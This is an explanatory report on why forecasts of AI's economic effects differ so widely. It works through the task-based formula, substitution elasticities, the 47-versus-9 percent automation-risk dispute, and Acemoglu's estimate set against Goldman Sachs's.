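# Why sober and alarmist studies of AI's economic effects disagree

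## How a study turns facts about AI into an economic forecast

Economic forecasts about artificial intelligence estimate how much AI will add to output, and how it will affect wages and jobs, over some number of years. Economists, banks, international organisations and AI research groups have published them steadily since 2023. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compares fourteen of them by how much they predict AI will add to annual growth. The predictions range from 0.07 percentage points, by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, to 30, from GATE, a model by the research group Epoch AI. The investment bank Goldman Sachs predicts 1.5.

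The last figure, GATE's 30 percent, is the total growth rate of the world economy, which already grows at about 3 percent, so the extra growth is nearer 27 points. The column also mixes several measures of output. Neither correction would noticeably narrow the gap between the lowest and highest figures. An economy that grows 2 percent a year doubles in about 35 years, while one that grows 30 percent a year doubles in under three. Economists usually define *explosive growth* as growth of 30 percent a year or more for the whole economy.

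In this report, a "sober" study predicts a small economic effect from AI and an "alarmist" study predicts a large one. The labels don't describe the quality of the evidence or whether the effect is good or bad. GATE's forecast of enormous wealth, for example, is alarmist. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, uses "alarmed" differently. His "alarmed" camp expects AI to replace much white-collar labour within roughly a decade, while his "excited" camp expects it to create more work than it removes. Someone who predicts a huge jobs boom would belong to his excited camp, but this report would call the forecast alarmist.

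### From capability to outcome

Most of these forecasts use what economists call the task-based view of the economy. A *task* is a unit of work, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history, and an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Either people or capital (machines, software and now AI systems) can do a given task, and firms assign it to whichever is cheaper. Contract review in a law firm illustrates the five things a forecaster using this view has to settle.

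*Exposure* is the share of an occupation's or an economy's tasks that AI could do or help with. The firm's contract reviews count as exposed even if no lawyer there has ever used a chatbot. *Diffusion* is the share of that exposed work on which people actually use AI. For example, the firm might use it for four reviews in ten. The *gain per task* is the fall in time or cost when somebody does use AI. If a review that took an hour now takes 38 minutes, the gain is a little over a third.

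The saving then goes to the lawyers as higher pay, to the clients as lower bills, or to the owners of the AI and the computers as profit. Who gets it depends a lot on whether the AI *augments* the lawyer, who still does the review but faster, or *automates* the review, so that no lawyer does it. Under automation, the whole wage for that work goes to capital, even if the AI is barely cheaper than the lawyer was. Economists call it "so-so automation" when AI displaces many workers but saves little money, and this is when wages are most likely to fall.

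The last step is to work out what the displaced lawyers do next. They may take up new tasks that AI has created, move to another firm, or change occupation, though changing occupation is slow. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) divides American jobs into cognitive ones (management, professional, sales and office work) and all others. In survey data for 2010–19, only about one in seven unemployed people who found a job moved from one group to the other.

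Productivity forecasts usually need only exposure, diffusion and the gain per task. Forecasts about jobs need all five steps, and anyone who predicts job losses from exposure alone is making assumptions about the other steps.

### The basic formula

Exposure, diffusion and the gain per task multiply together into a formula that turns up, in one version or another, in many of the published estimates:

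**TFP gain ≈ labour share × exposure × diffusion × gain per task**

or, in symbols, ΔTFP ≈ s_L × m × d × a.

*Total factor productivity*, or TFP, is output per combined unit of labour and capital. It rises when an economy gets more out of the same workers and machines. The *labour share* (s_L) is the part of national income that goes to workers, about 60 percent in the United States. The formula includes it because m measures tasks as a fraction of the wage bill, and wages are only part of the cost of production. Tasks that make up a tenth of the wage bill therefore account for about 6 percent of all costs.

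Korinek and colleagues work an example for the year 2030, with numbers they assume for the middle one of three scenarios. AI affects 30 percent of the economy's tasks, people use it for 40 percent of the work in those tasks, and the gain is 0.45:

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

or about 3 percent. AI is then involved in 12 percent of the work people did before it arrived, which comes to roughly 7 percent of all costs, and the economy saves a good part of that 7 percent.

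The 0.45 is a natural logarithm. It means that output per unit of cost on the task rises by 57 percent, or equivalently that the cost of the task falls by 36 percent. The three figures are nearly equal for a small gain, but here they differ enough that the formula would give 4.1 percent with 0.57 and 2.6 percent with 0.36. A reader who compares two studies has to check which version each study uses.

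Because the terms are multiplied together, moderate disagreements compound. If one forecaster's estimates of exposure, diffusion, and the gain per task are each a little more than twice another's, the first forecast will be about ten times the second, even though neither forecaster holds an outlandish view.

### Why the formula works, and when it stops working

The formula comes from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. The theorem holds for an efficient economy, where labour and capital are already used where they are worth most. If one producer becomes slightly more productive, TFP rises by that improvement multiplied by the producer's sales as a share of GDP. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) applied the theorem to tasks instead of producers, and several later studies adopted this version.

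If something that costs 4 percent of GDP becomes 1 percent cheaper to make, the economy has 0.04 percent of GDP to spare. People will then change what they buy and where they work, but because resources were already in their best use, these small changes add almost nothing to the gain. The theorem is convenient because the forecaster doesn't need to know how the parts of the economy fit together.

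Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, explain that Hulten's theorem is a first-order approximation, accurate only for small changes. They compare Walmart with electricity generation. Each has sales of roughly 4 percent of US GDP, so the theorem implies that a large failure of either one would do equal damage, which is hard to believe. When a change is large, spending shares themselves move, in a direction that depends on how easily people can replace one thing with another. When Baqaee and Farhi allowed for this in the oil shocks of the 1970s, the estimated loss of world output rose from 0.23 to 0.61 percent.

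The formula lacks the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ (sigma), which measures how readily the economy replaces one input or task with another when their relative costs change. Tea and coffee have a high elasticity, because many people will switch to tea if the price of coffee doubles. Coffee and cups have a very low elasticity, because people need cups to drink coffee however cheap it becomes. At σ = 0.5, a 10 percent fall in the relative cost of a task raises its relative use by only about 5 percent, so its share of spending shrinks, and money and workers shift to the tasks that did not get cheaper. When σ is above 1, spending shifts towards the cheaper task instead.

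How much this matters depends on the size of the change. Suppose AI lowers the cost of a group of tasks that make up a tenth of all spending. With a standard production function, of the kind Korinek and colleagues use, and with labour and capital free to move, total output rises as follows:

| Fall in the cost of those tasks | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.0 percent | 1.1 percent | 1.1 percent |
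| 99 percent | 21 percent | 58 percent | nearly elevenfold |

The middle column shows the result of the basic formula, with the gain in logs. The choice of σ makes little difference in the top row. In the bottom row, the same facts about AI produce a moderate gain, a very large one, or one that would transform the economy, depending on σ. At σ = 0.5, output would rise by only about 23 percent even if those tasks became completely free. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the tasks that remain scarce "weak links". They point out that if an economy had infinite output of every task but one, its total output would equal the output of that one.

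Economists disagree about σ partly because it has no single value. Baqaee and Farhi note that whole industries tend to be poor substitutes for each other, while firms within an industry are good ones. The review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) similarly warns that the elasticity between labour and capital may differ substantially between the whole economy and a single firm. Two teams can therefore both measure σ correctly and report values on opposite sides of 1. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 across tasks, and acknowledge that estimates range from below 1 to above 1.

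### Who else responds, and by when

A *partial equilibrium* study counts only the direct effect on the people a change affects. If AI answers half of a call centre's calls, such a study counts the agents who lose their jobs. A *general equilibrium* study also counts how prices, wages, spending and jobs elsewhere respond. The call centre's clients pay less, so they lower their prices or hire salespeople. If they lower their prices, their customers spend the savings on something else. The former agents compete for other jobs and perhaps push down wages there.

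These responses can enlarge or shrink the direct effect. As Cunningham summarises it, the forecast by the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries, has three parts: the direct gain in each industry, a further gain because each industry's cheaper products are inputs for others, and a loss as industries with slow productivity growth come to make up more of GDP. A study that counts wider responses still has to choose which to include. Korinek and colleagues let wages, investment and hiring adjust, but leave out the loop in which layoffs reduce spending and so cause more layoffs.

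A study's *time horizon* covers both the end date of its forecast and whether it assumes AI will improve before then. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses a version of Hulten's theorem with exposure of 19.9 percent, close to what Acemoglu assumes, but it projects larger gains per task as models get better, with the time a task takes falling 8 percent a year. This gives a productivity gain of 0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57, or about 20 percent over ten years.

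Improvements in the models account for a good part of that figure, but two other things raise it. The multiplication has no term for diffusion, so it assumes all the exposed work is done with AI. It also uses a productivity gain of 175 percent (the 1.751), which is far outside the range where the formula is a safe approximation. Written as a fall in cost, the same gain is about 64 percent, and the multiplication then gives 7 percent instead of 20.

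### The same result in different units

*Labour productivity* is output per hour or per worker. It rises when TFP rises and when workers get more capital. The two usually happen together, because better technology makes investment more profitable, and firms buy more equipment until the return falls back to normal. So a forecast for labour productivity is normally larger than the TFP forecast it comes from. The same OECD forecast for the United States is 0.25 to 0.6 points a year as TFP and 0.4 to 0.9 points as labour productivity.

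GDP rises even more if capital accumulates quickly. In the scenario behind the worked example, TFP in 2030 is 3.1 percent above the path it would have followed without AI, and GDP is 8.3 percent above. Most of the difference between the two gains comes from a capital stock that is 13.8 percent larger. The headline figure also depends on whether a study reports a level or a yearly rate. Spread over the six years from 2024, the TFP gain is about half a percentage point a year. But the scenario's effects are concentrated near the end, and in the twelve months to 2030 GDP grows by 5.4 percent instead of 2 percent. A press release could truthfully report either "half a point a year" or "growth more than doubles" from the same model run.

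The most common mistake is confusing levels with rates, and it happens in both directions. Acemoglu's headline estimate is a total rise in TFP of 0.71 percent over ten years. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) warns readers that this is not 0.71 percentage points a year, which the blog's author would have found plausible, but about 0.07. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) finds a "25-fold difference" between Acemoglu and the economist Anton Korinek, whose most dramatic scenarios reach growth of 18 percent a year. That ratio divides a yearly rate, 18, by a ten-year total, 0.71. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives Acemoglu's forecast for GDP as 1.1 to 1.6 percent over the decade, or roughly 0.1 to 0.2 points a year. Korinek's scenario adds about 16 points a year to normal growth, so the real gap is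 about a hundredfold.

A *level effect* makes an economy permanently richer by some percentage, after which growth returns to its old rate. A *growth effect* raises the growth rate itself, so the gain gets larger every year. The two are hard to tell apart in the data over a short horizon, but over a long one the growth effect matters far more. One extra percentage point of growth a year makes an economy 10 percent larger after a decade and 64 percent larger after fifty years.

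### Where the studies part

Once forecasts are in the same units, the remaining differences come from five choices. Researchers define tasks differently, so they disagree about how much of an occupation AI can affect. Their estimates of how much time AI saves depend on whether they use an experiment, a survey or a projection. They assume different elasticities of substitution, often without stating them. They forecast over different periods, which determines how widely AI spreads and how much it improves. Finally, some estimate effects on the whole economy, while others consider only the workers or firms directly affected.

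Any of the five can be a *crux*, a question whose answer would move the two sides of a dispute closer together, but none is a crux in every dispute. Two economists who put σ at 0.5 and 2 expect nearly the same result if AI lowers the cost of a tenth of the economy by 10 percent, so they have no reason to argue about σ. If one of them comes to expect a fall of 99 percent instead, σ becomes almost the only thing worth arguing about.

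## Are 47 percent or 9 percent of jobs at risk?

The best-known dispute about how many jobs machines could do began nearly a decade before ChatGPT. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated that 47 percent of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) put the figure at 9 percent. The second paper applied the first paper's scores for each occupation to individual workers, using no new information about the technology.

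### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 percent

At Oxford, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne started with O*NET, a US government database of the tasks, skills and abilities that each occupation requires. It had usable data on 702 occupations, which covered 97 percent of American employment.

They and a group of machine learning researchers read the task descriptions for 70 of these occupations, choosing the ones they felt most confident about. They labeled an occupation 1 if they thought the best computer-controlled equipment of the day could do all of its tasks, assuming enough data was available, and 0 otherwise.

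Frey and Osborne needed a rule based on the 70 occupations that they could use to score the rest. They argued that three kinds of work would take longest to automate, and they picked nine O*NET ratings to measure them. For perception and manipulation, they used finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped spaces. For creative intelligence, they used originality and knowledge of the fine arts. For social intelligence, they used social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others. The ratings describe how much of an ability a job needs. On the manual dexterity scale, for example, screwing in a light bulb is low and open-heart surgery is high.

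They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to predict the 1s and 0s from the nine ratings. It computes

P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

where f is a score that depends on the ratings. If f is 0 the probability is 0.5, and if f is 3 it is 0.95. The simplest version makes f a weighted sum of the ratings. Frey and Osborne got better results from a Gaussian process, a method that gives similar values of f to occupations with similar ratings, and goes back towards a probability of 0.5 for occupations unlike any of the 70.

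To check the classifier, the researchers trained it on half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the other half, repeating this for a hundred random splits. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, it ranked the pair correctly about 89 percent of the time. This is a good result, but it only shows that the labels followed a consistent pattern. If the researchers had consistently overrated what machines could do, the classifier would have learned to do the same.

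Finally, they called an occupation high-risk if its probability was 0.7 or more and low-risk if it was below 0.3. High-risk occupations employed 47 percent of workers, or about 65 million people, and low-risk ones employed 33 percent. The 47 percent includes every worker in the high-risk occupations, such as bookkeepers (0.98) and retail salespeople (0.92), and no workers from other occupations.

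### How much depends on the threshold

Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, redid the count with other thresholds. They also replaced the Gaussian process with a logit model, the simplest version of the classifier. The table gives the share of American employees above each threshold.

| Threshold | Frey and Osborne's probabilities | Simple logit model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 percent | 57.5 percent |
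| 0.7 | 48 percent | 54 percent |
| 0.9 | 31 percent | 38 percent |
| 0.95 | 17 percent | 30.5 percent |

There is no technical reason to set the cutoff for high risk at 0.7 rather than 0.6 or 0.9, and a different cutoff could have put the headline figure anywhere from a sixth to nearly two-thirds of jobs.

Coelli and Borland also doubted the labels. Frey and Osborne gave accountants and auditors a 1, meaning automatable, even though O*NET's description of that job includes interpreting records and advising on financial systems. They also treated manual dexterity as an obstacle to automation, yet the occupations they scored as high-risk require more of it on average than the low-risk ones (36 against 22).

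### From job titles to individual jobs

Arntz and colleagues objected that people with the same job title do different things. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 percent chance of being automatable, but only 24 percent of these clerks do their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Among retail salespeople, the share is 4 percent.

To take this into account, they used PIAAC, an OECD survey in which workers in many countries report what they do in their jobs. The American part of the survey records only broad occupational groups, so each worker matched several of Frey and Osborne's scores. The team dealt with this in a loop:

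1. They estimated how the scores varied with workers' tasks and other characteristics.
2. They used that relationship to predict a score for each worker.
3. They gave more weight to whichever of the worker's possible scores lay closest to the prediction, and then estimated the relationship again.

They repeated the loop until the weights stopped changing. This gave each worker a separate score, and 9 percent of American workers scored 0.7 or more. The average for the 21 countries was also 9 percent, ranging from 6 percent in Korea and Estonia to 12 percent in Germany and Austria.

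Suppose ten people work as records clerks, an occupation that scores 0.74. If we count by job title, all ten are above the line. But if three of them file documents all day and score 0.95, while the other seven also deal with the public and score 0.65, the average is still 0.74, and counting by job puts only three above the line.

Counting by job instead of by occupation can also raise the figure. Suppose four of ten clerks scored 0.9 and the other six scored 0.5. Their average would be 0.66, which is below the 0.7 cutoff for high risk, so a count by occupation would include none of them, while a count by job would include four. The figure fell from 47 to 9 percent because most of Frey and Osborne's occupations scored near 0 or 1, while the new scores for individual workers clustered in the middle, below the cutoff.

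Workers with the same job title may differ enough to explain the lower estimate, but grouping different occupations together would also lower it. Suppose a broad group in the survey contains ten cashiers who score 0.95 and ten shop supervisors who score 0.35, and all twenty give similar answers. The best prediction for each is 0.65, so the number above the 0.7 cutoff for high risk falls from ten to zero, although nobody's job has changed. Coelli and Borland think this explains most of the fall from 47 to 9 percent, because PIAAC divides American workers into only 39 occupational groups.

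In their follow-up, *Revisiting the Risk of Automation*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2017) found that, other things equal, allowing for differences between workers lowers the American figure from 38 to 9 percent. The drop from 47 to 38 percent must therefore have some other cause, probably the change of data.

### What Frey and Osborne answered

Osborne and Frey (2018) replied in *Automation and the future of work* that the 9 percent model includes workers' sex, education and income as well as their tasks, so it rates a taxi driver with a doctorate as safer from self-driving cars than one without. This is a fair criticism, though income may partly reflect differences in the work that the survey doesn't cover.

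They also doubted that people with the same job title differ enough to explain such a large gap. Even if they do, firms can reorganise work to suit a machine. Farm labourers' work in 1900 varied somewhat with soil and weather, yet nearly all farms in rich countries adopted the tractor. I think the choice between the two figures depends mainly on how far firms can reorganise work in this way. A bookkeeper may meet colleagues because the work requires it, or only because the office has always run that way. The survey records the meetings but not the reason for them, and the 9 percent figure is convincing only if the work usually requires them.

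Osborne and Frey also discussed a later OECD study, which put 14 percent of jobs across member countries above the 0.7 line and another 32 percent between 0.5 and 0.7. Lowering the line to 0.5 would have raised the total to 46 percent.

### What the two numbers claim

Both numbers estimate the share of existing jobs that machines could technically do. Neither comes with a date or allows for what the machines would cost, whether the law would permit them, or what new jobs might appear. Frey and Osborne wrote that they did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated. Arntz and colleagues, just as careful about the 9 percent, expected firms to adopt the technology slowly and workers to switch to other tasks. They also cited an estimate that computerisation added a net 11.6 million jobs in 27 European countries between 1999 and 2010.

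Many readers took the numbers as forecasts anyway. The New Statesman attached a date to the 47 percent ("by the 2030s") and reported that a chief architect of Finland's basic income trial had cited the study. The headline of Reason's *Good News* also turned the sober figure into a forecast that robots would steal "only 9 percent" of jobs.

In 2018 Osborne and Frey protested that their study "wasn't even a prediction", but they were partly responsible for people reading it as one. In the 2013 paper they expected that the high-risk jobs could be automated "relatively soon, perhaps over the next decade or two", and suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline. They also helped the BBC build an online tool, "Will a robot take your job?", according to a submission to REF, the British assessment of university research. Even *Robot-proof* (2019), from the Oxford Martin School, where they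 worked, called the 47 percent a "startling prediction".

Coelli and Borland compared the probabilities with what happened to American employment between 2013 and 2018. Employment grew by about 7 percent in the high-risk occupations and 11 percent in the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The individual probabilities were a better guide than the high-risk category, since occupations with higher probabilities grew more slowly. But that relationship largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for whether the work was routine and whether it was manual, which economists had already been taking into account for years. Five years is a short test of a claim about "a decade or two", but the number of personal care aides, a high-risk occupation, nearly doubled in that time.

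### Possible and observed exposure to language models

After language models arrived, researchers began to rate individual tasks instead of whole occupations. The most widely used ratings come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023). According to *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), they give a task a score of 1 if a language model alone could halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is the average score of its tasks.

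These scores measure something different from Frey and Osborne's. A lawyer whose tasks all score 1 could do the same work in half the time, but AI couldn't necessarily do the job without the lawyer. The scale also has a threshold, so a task that AI shortens by 40 percent scores 0. The ratings assume a model that can read at most 2,000 words at a time and knows nothing about recent events. Current models are far more capable, so the ratings probably understate what AI could do in 2026.

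Massenkoff and McCrory, who work with data from the AI company Anthropic, measured how much of this potential people actually use. They matched conversations with Anthropic's model Claude to O*NET tasks, and counted a task as covered if language models could in theory speed it up and people used Claude for it often enough at work. They gave full weight to tasks that people hand over completely and half weight to tasks where Claude only assists. For each occupation, they then averaged the results across tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

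In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks, but Claude covered only 33 percent. Among individual occupations, computer programmers had the highest coverage, at 75 percent. Thirty percent of American workers, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics, had no coverage. A task counts as covered once it passes the minimum, even if most workers still do it by hand, so coverage doesn't measure diffusion. On the other hand, work people do with other companies' models doesn't count.

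Frey and Osborne expected a different group of workers to be at risk than the one at the top of this list. Their high-risk jobs in 2013 were mostly low-paid, and the classifier put engineers and scientists in the safe group because their work needs originality. In the 2026 data, the most exposed quarter of workers earn 47 percent more than those with no exposure and are almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree. Any exposure score is partly a guess about which abilities machines will acquire next, and the 2013 guess about creative work turned out to be a poor one.

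### Do exposure scores predict who uses AI?

Massenkoff and McCrory offer some evidence that a score based on real use is better than theoretical ratings. For every additional 10 percentage points of coverage, the US government's forecast of an occupation's job growth to 2034 is 0.6 points lower. The theoretical ratings alone have no such relationship with the forecast.

However, Claude's users are not representative of the workforce. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude but only 3.4 percent of American jobs (Yin and Ogut 2026, *Who Uses AI?*). When Yin and Ogut reweighted the scores to match the workforce, their link with projected job growth shrank by 45 percent. The choice of platform matters even more in studies that use such scores to test whether employment is falling in exposed occupations.

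Another problem is that a chat log rarely shows what the user does for a living. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, point out that more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations fall under editing written material, a task that O*NET lists only for occupations that employ 2.4 percent of workers. Most of this editing is probably part of other work, such as writing a legal document or a research report.

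Bick and colleagues instead surveyed workers in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed respondents the ten most important tasks for their occupation and asked which ones they did and which of those they used AI for. The theoretical exposure scores explained between 5 and 53 percent of the differences in AI use across occupations, depending on the score. Clerical and administrative workers in particular used AI less than their scores suggested, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills.

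Cost may be another reason. Suppose AI can do an hour's work for €20, counting the software and the time somebody spends checking the result. A firm saves money by using it for a task that a lawyer does for €60 an hour, but loses money by using it for one that a clerk does for €15, even if both tasks are equally exposed. *Beyond Exposure* (Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues, 2026) introduces an index based on this idea, which economists call comparative advantage. The index compares AI's productivity and cost on each task with the worker's productivity and wage. In a representative survey of German employees, it explained almost 60 percent of the differences in AI use across occupations, while exposure alone explained 14 percent. The two measures differed substantially for about 30 percent of workers.

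The comparison somewhat favors the index, because the researchers inferred the cost of using AI from workers' actual use of it, information that exposure scores don't contain. Predicting adoption in another country, or a few years later, would be a harder test. But even a smaller advantage for the index would suggest that exposure scores are poor forecasts of who will use AI.

Bick and colleagues found that workers in the same occupation differ a lot in whether they use AI, which a single score for the occupation cannot explain. In four out of five occupations, more than 20 percent of workers used AI, but only one occupation in six passed 70 percent, and no single task was done with AI by that large a share of workers. Workers with more experience of AI used it for more of their tasks, which suggests that people learn on one task and then try others. If that is right, AI use will keep spreading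 within occupations even if the models stop improving.

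## How much will AI raise productivity? Acemoglu against Goldman Sachs

Exposure scores estimate how much work AI could be used for, and surveys estimate how much it is used for now. A productivity forecast also has to estimate how much AI saves on that work and how much of the work firms will use it for within the forecast period. The two best-known forecasts for the United States differ widely. Acemoglu expects AI to raise TFP by at most 0.66 percent in total over ten years. Economists at Goldman Sachs expect it to raise annual labour productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points for ten years.

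### Acemoglu's estimate, line by line

Acemoglu first estimated how much work is exposed to AI. Eloundou and colleagues had asked GPT-4 what share of the activities in each task AI could handle, from none to all in steps of a quarter. Acemoglu counted a task as exposed only if that share was above half. When he weighted occupations by their total wages, the exposed tasks made up 20 percent of the wage bill.

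AI may be able to do a task but cost more than the worker. Svanberg and colleagues studied the cost of automating work with computer vision, AI that interprets images. Acemoglu used their study to estimate that firms could profitably automate 23 percent of exposed tasks within ten years. He had no such figure for language models, so he applied the 23 percent to all exposed tasks, and admitted that this was "not an innocuous step". By this estimate, firms could profitably automate 4.6 percent of all tasks in that time.

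For the time saved he averaged two early experiments, one with professionals who wrote 40 percent faster with ChatGPT and one with customer-support agents who worked 14 percent faster with an AI assistant. The average is 27 percent. Wages are about 53.5 percent of costs in the industries where exposed tasks are found, so saving 27 percent of the labour lowers the total cost of a task by 14.4 percent. Multiplied together:

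0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

This is 0.66 percent over ten years, or a little under 0.07 points a year.

The first version of the paper, from April 2024, gives 0.71 percent, a figure many articles still quote. The exposed share, the profitable share and the time saved are the same in both versions, so the difference must come from the labour share. A result of 0.71 percent requires a labour share of about 0.57, close to the average for all American industries.

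Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 percent is too high, because the experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Easy tasks, such as keeping equipment service records, have a clear measure of success and a simple rule for achieving it. Hard ones, such as diagnosing a patient or interviewing people who apply for a credit card, depend on context, and AI has to learn them mostly by copying what people do. His research assistant sorted 500 exposed tasks by hand, and a program trained on these sorted the rest. This method classed about 73 percent of the exposed work as easy. For the hard tasks he assumed a labour saving of 7 percent, half of what the support agents achieved, which lowered his estimate to 0.53 percent.

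The 7 percent is a guess, but it has a limited effect on the estimate. If AI saved nothing on hard tasks, the estimate would be about 0.48 percent, and if it saved as much on them as on easy ones, the estimate would be 0.66 percent again.

To get from TFP to GDP, Acemoglu assumed that firms add capital in proportion to the TFP gain. With a capital share of 43 percent, this multiplies the gain by 1 / (1 − 0.43), or 1.75. GDP is then 1.16 percent higher after ten years, or 0.93 percent higher after adjusting for the hard tasks. If firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier waves of automation, GDP is 1.4 to 1.56 percent higher.

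He gave two more reasons to treat these numbers as upper limits. Firms take years to reorganise around a new technology, and a survey he cited found that less than 1.5 percent of American businesses had any investment in AI in 2019. That figure is now out of date, since about 70 percent of firms in a survey of four rich countries were using AI by the winter of 2025–26.

### How Goldman Sachs reached 1.5 points

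Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues (2023), in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, also started from O*NET. They judged that AI could automate 13 of its 39 general work activities, including processing information and scheduling, and assumed it could do them up to a difficulty of 4 on O*NET's seven-point scale. Working out the interest cost of financing a new building is a 4, and analysing the cost of medical care in all American hospitals is a 6. They left out jobs that people do mainly outdoors or with their hands. On these assumptions, AI could automate a quarter of American work.

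At this point Acemoglu multiplied by the time saved, but the Goldman team sorted jobs into three groups. They assumed that AI would replace workers in jobs where it could do at least half of the work, which make up 7 percent of employment. Another 63 percent of workers would keep their jobs and become more productive, and 30 percent would be little affected. The forecast is the sum of the wages saved on replaced workers, the extra output of those who stay, and the output of replaced workers once they find new and slightly less productive jobs.

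Most of the 1.5 points comes from workers who keep their jobs. When the team assumed that AI replaced nobody, the boost fell only to 1.2 points. Their evidence for this part is five studies of firms that had adopted AI, in which output per worker grew between 1.7 and 6.8 points a year faster after adoption. One of the five, with 1.9 points, is by Acemoglu and co-authors. All five date from 2022 or earlier and cover older kinds of AI, so the forecast contains hardly any evidence about generative AI, which is its subject. Firms that adopt a technology early are also often the ones that stand to gain most.

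The ten years of faster growth begin when about half of all businesses have adopted the technology. The electric motor and the personal computer reached that level roughly twenty years after their invention. The team also estimated that the boost would fall to 0.3 points if AI turns out much less capable than they assumed, rise to 2.9 if it is much more capable, and be about 0.5 if the gains take thirty years to arrive. They considered all these estimates too uncertain to include in the bank's regular forecasts.

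### The two forecasts in the same units

Goldman Sachs's extra 1.5 points a year compounds to about 16 percent over ten years. Acemoglu's comparable figure is the 1.16 percent for GDP, because he holds the number of workers fixed. The gap is therefore about fourteenfold. Many summaries compare 1.5 with 0.07 instead, which makes it look more than twentyfold.

The table starts from Acemoglu's calculation and changes one input at a time. The labour productivity column uses his own multiplier of 1.75.

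| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | TFP after ten years | Labour productivity after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 percent | 1.2 percent |
| Exposure of 25 percent, as at Goldman Sachs | 0.83 percent | 1.5 percent |
| Labour saving of 36 percent, from adding a programming experiment | 0.89 percent | 1.6 percent |
| All exposed work is worth doing with AI | 2.9 percent | 5.1 percent |
| All three changes | 4.8 percent | 8.4 percent |
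| Goldman Sachs forecast | about 9 percent | 16 percent |

The share of exposed work that is worth giving to AI matters far more than the other two inputs, but it has the weakest support, since the 23 percent figure comes from a study of image recognition. When Acemoglu assumed that computer vision would get 10 percent cheaper every year, the share rose only to 30 percent and the estimate to about 0.9 percent.

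All three changes together give only half of the Goldman figure. With exposure at a quarter and no filter for profitability, AI would have to save about 68 percent of the labour on every exposed task to reach the full figure. The studies of early adopters imply gains of that size, but the experiments Acemoglu used do not.

The two forecasts also cover different decades. Acemoglu's ten years began in 2024. Goldman Sachs added dates to its forecast in October 2023, and its *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* forecasts that AI will add 0.4 percentage points to American growth by 2034. Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman Lifts US, Global Long-Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost* (2023) puts the boost at 0.1 points in 2027. If the boost rises steadily between those years, AI will have added about 2 percent to GDP by the end of 2034. That is less than twice Acemoglu's 1.16 percent, so most of the fourteenfold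 gap comes from growth after the mid-2030s, which he does not forecast.

### Other teams, same formula

Several teams have since used Acemoglu's method with different numbers. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), from a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, adds an adoption timeline based on earlier technologies. According to Cunningham's list of the inputs, the group counted a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its tasks, which covered about 40 percent of GDP, twice Acemoglu's share. They kept his 23 percent and assumed the labour saving would grow from about 25 percent now to 40 percent over the coming decades.

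The Penn Wharton Budget Model estimates that AI will raise productivity by 1.5 percent by 2035, nearly 3 percent by 2055 and 3.7 percent by 2075. These are increases in the level of productivity, not in its annual growth rate. AI's contribution to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032, then fades as adoption levels off.

In *Miracle or Myth?* (2024), the OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief assume cost savings of about 30 percent, close to Acemoglu's 27 percent for labour costs. But they estimate a larger gain, adding 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Their projected adoption rates explain much of the difference, as does the further gain when industries sell each other cheaper inputs.

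By contrast, slow-growing industries hold down the total gain, which economists call the Baumol effect. Suppose people spend half their money on software and half on nursing care, and AI makes software workers 20 percent more productive. Hulten's theorem puts the total gain at 10 percent. But if people want software and care in fixed proportions, some software workers have to move into nursing, and total output rises by only about 9 percent. If software workers became ten times as productive, output would rise by 82 percent, and however productive they became, it could never more than double.

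Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, repeated the exercise for 65 American industries and found that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP. How fast firms adopt AI matters about as much as what it can do. For the G7 countries, the OECD estimates that AI would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to labour productivity if adoption is slow, and up to 1.3 if AI becomes more capable and spreads as fast as mobile phones did (reported in Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth*, 2026).

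Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, estimated that AI will add 0.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth if it resembles the digital technologies of the late 1990s in the United States, and 1.3 points if it resembles electricity in 1920s Europe. They also applied Acemoglu's formula with their own reading of the evidence and got a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points, with a median of 0.68.

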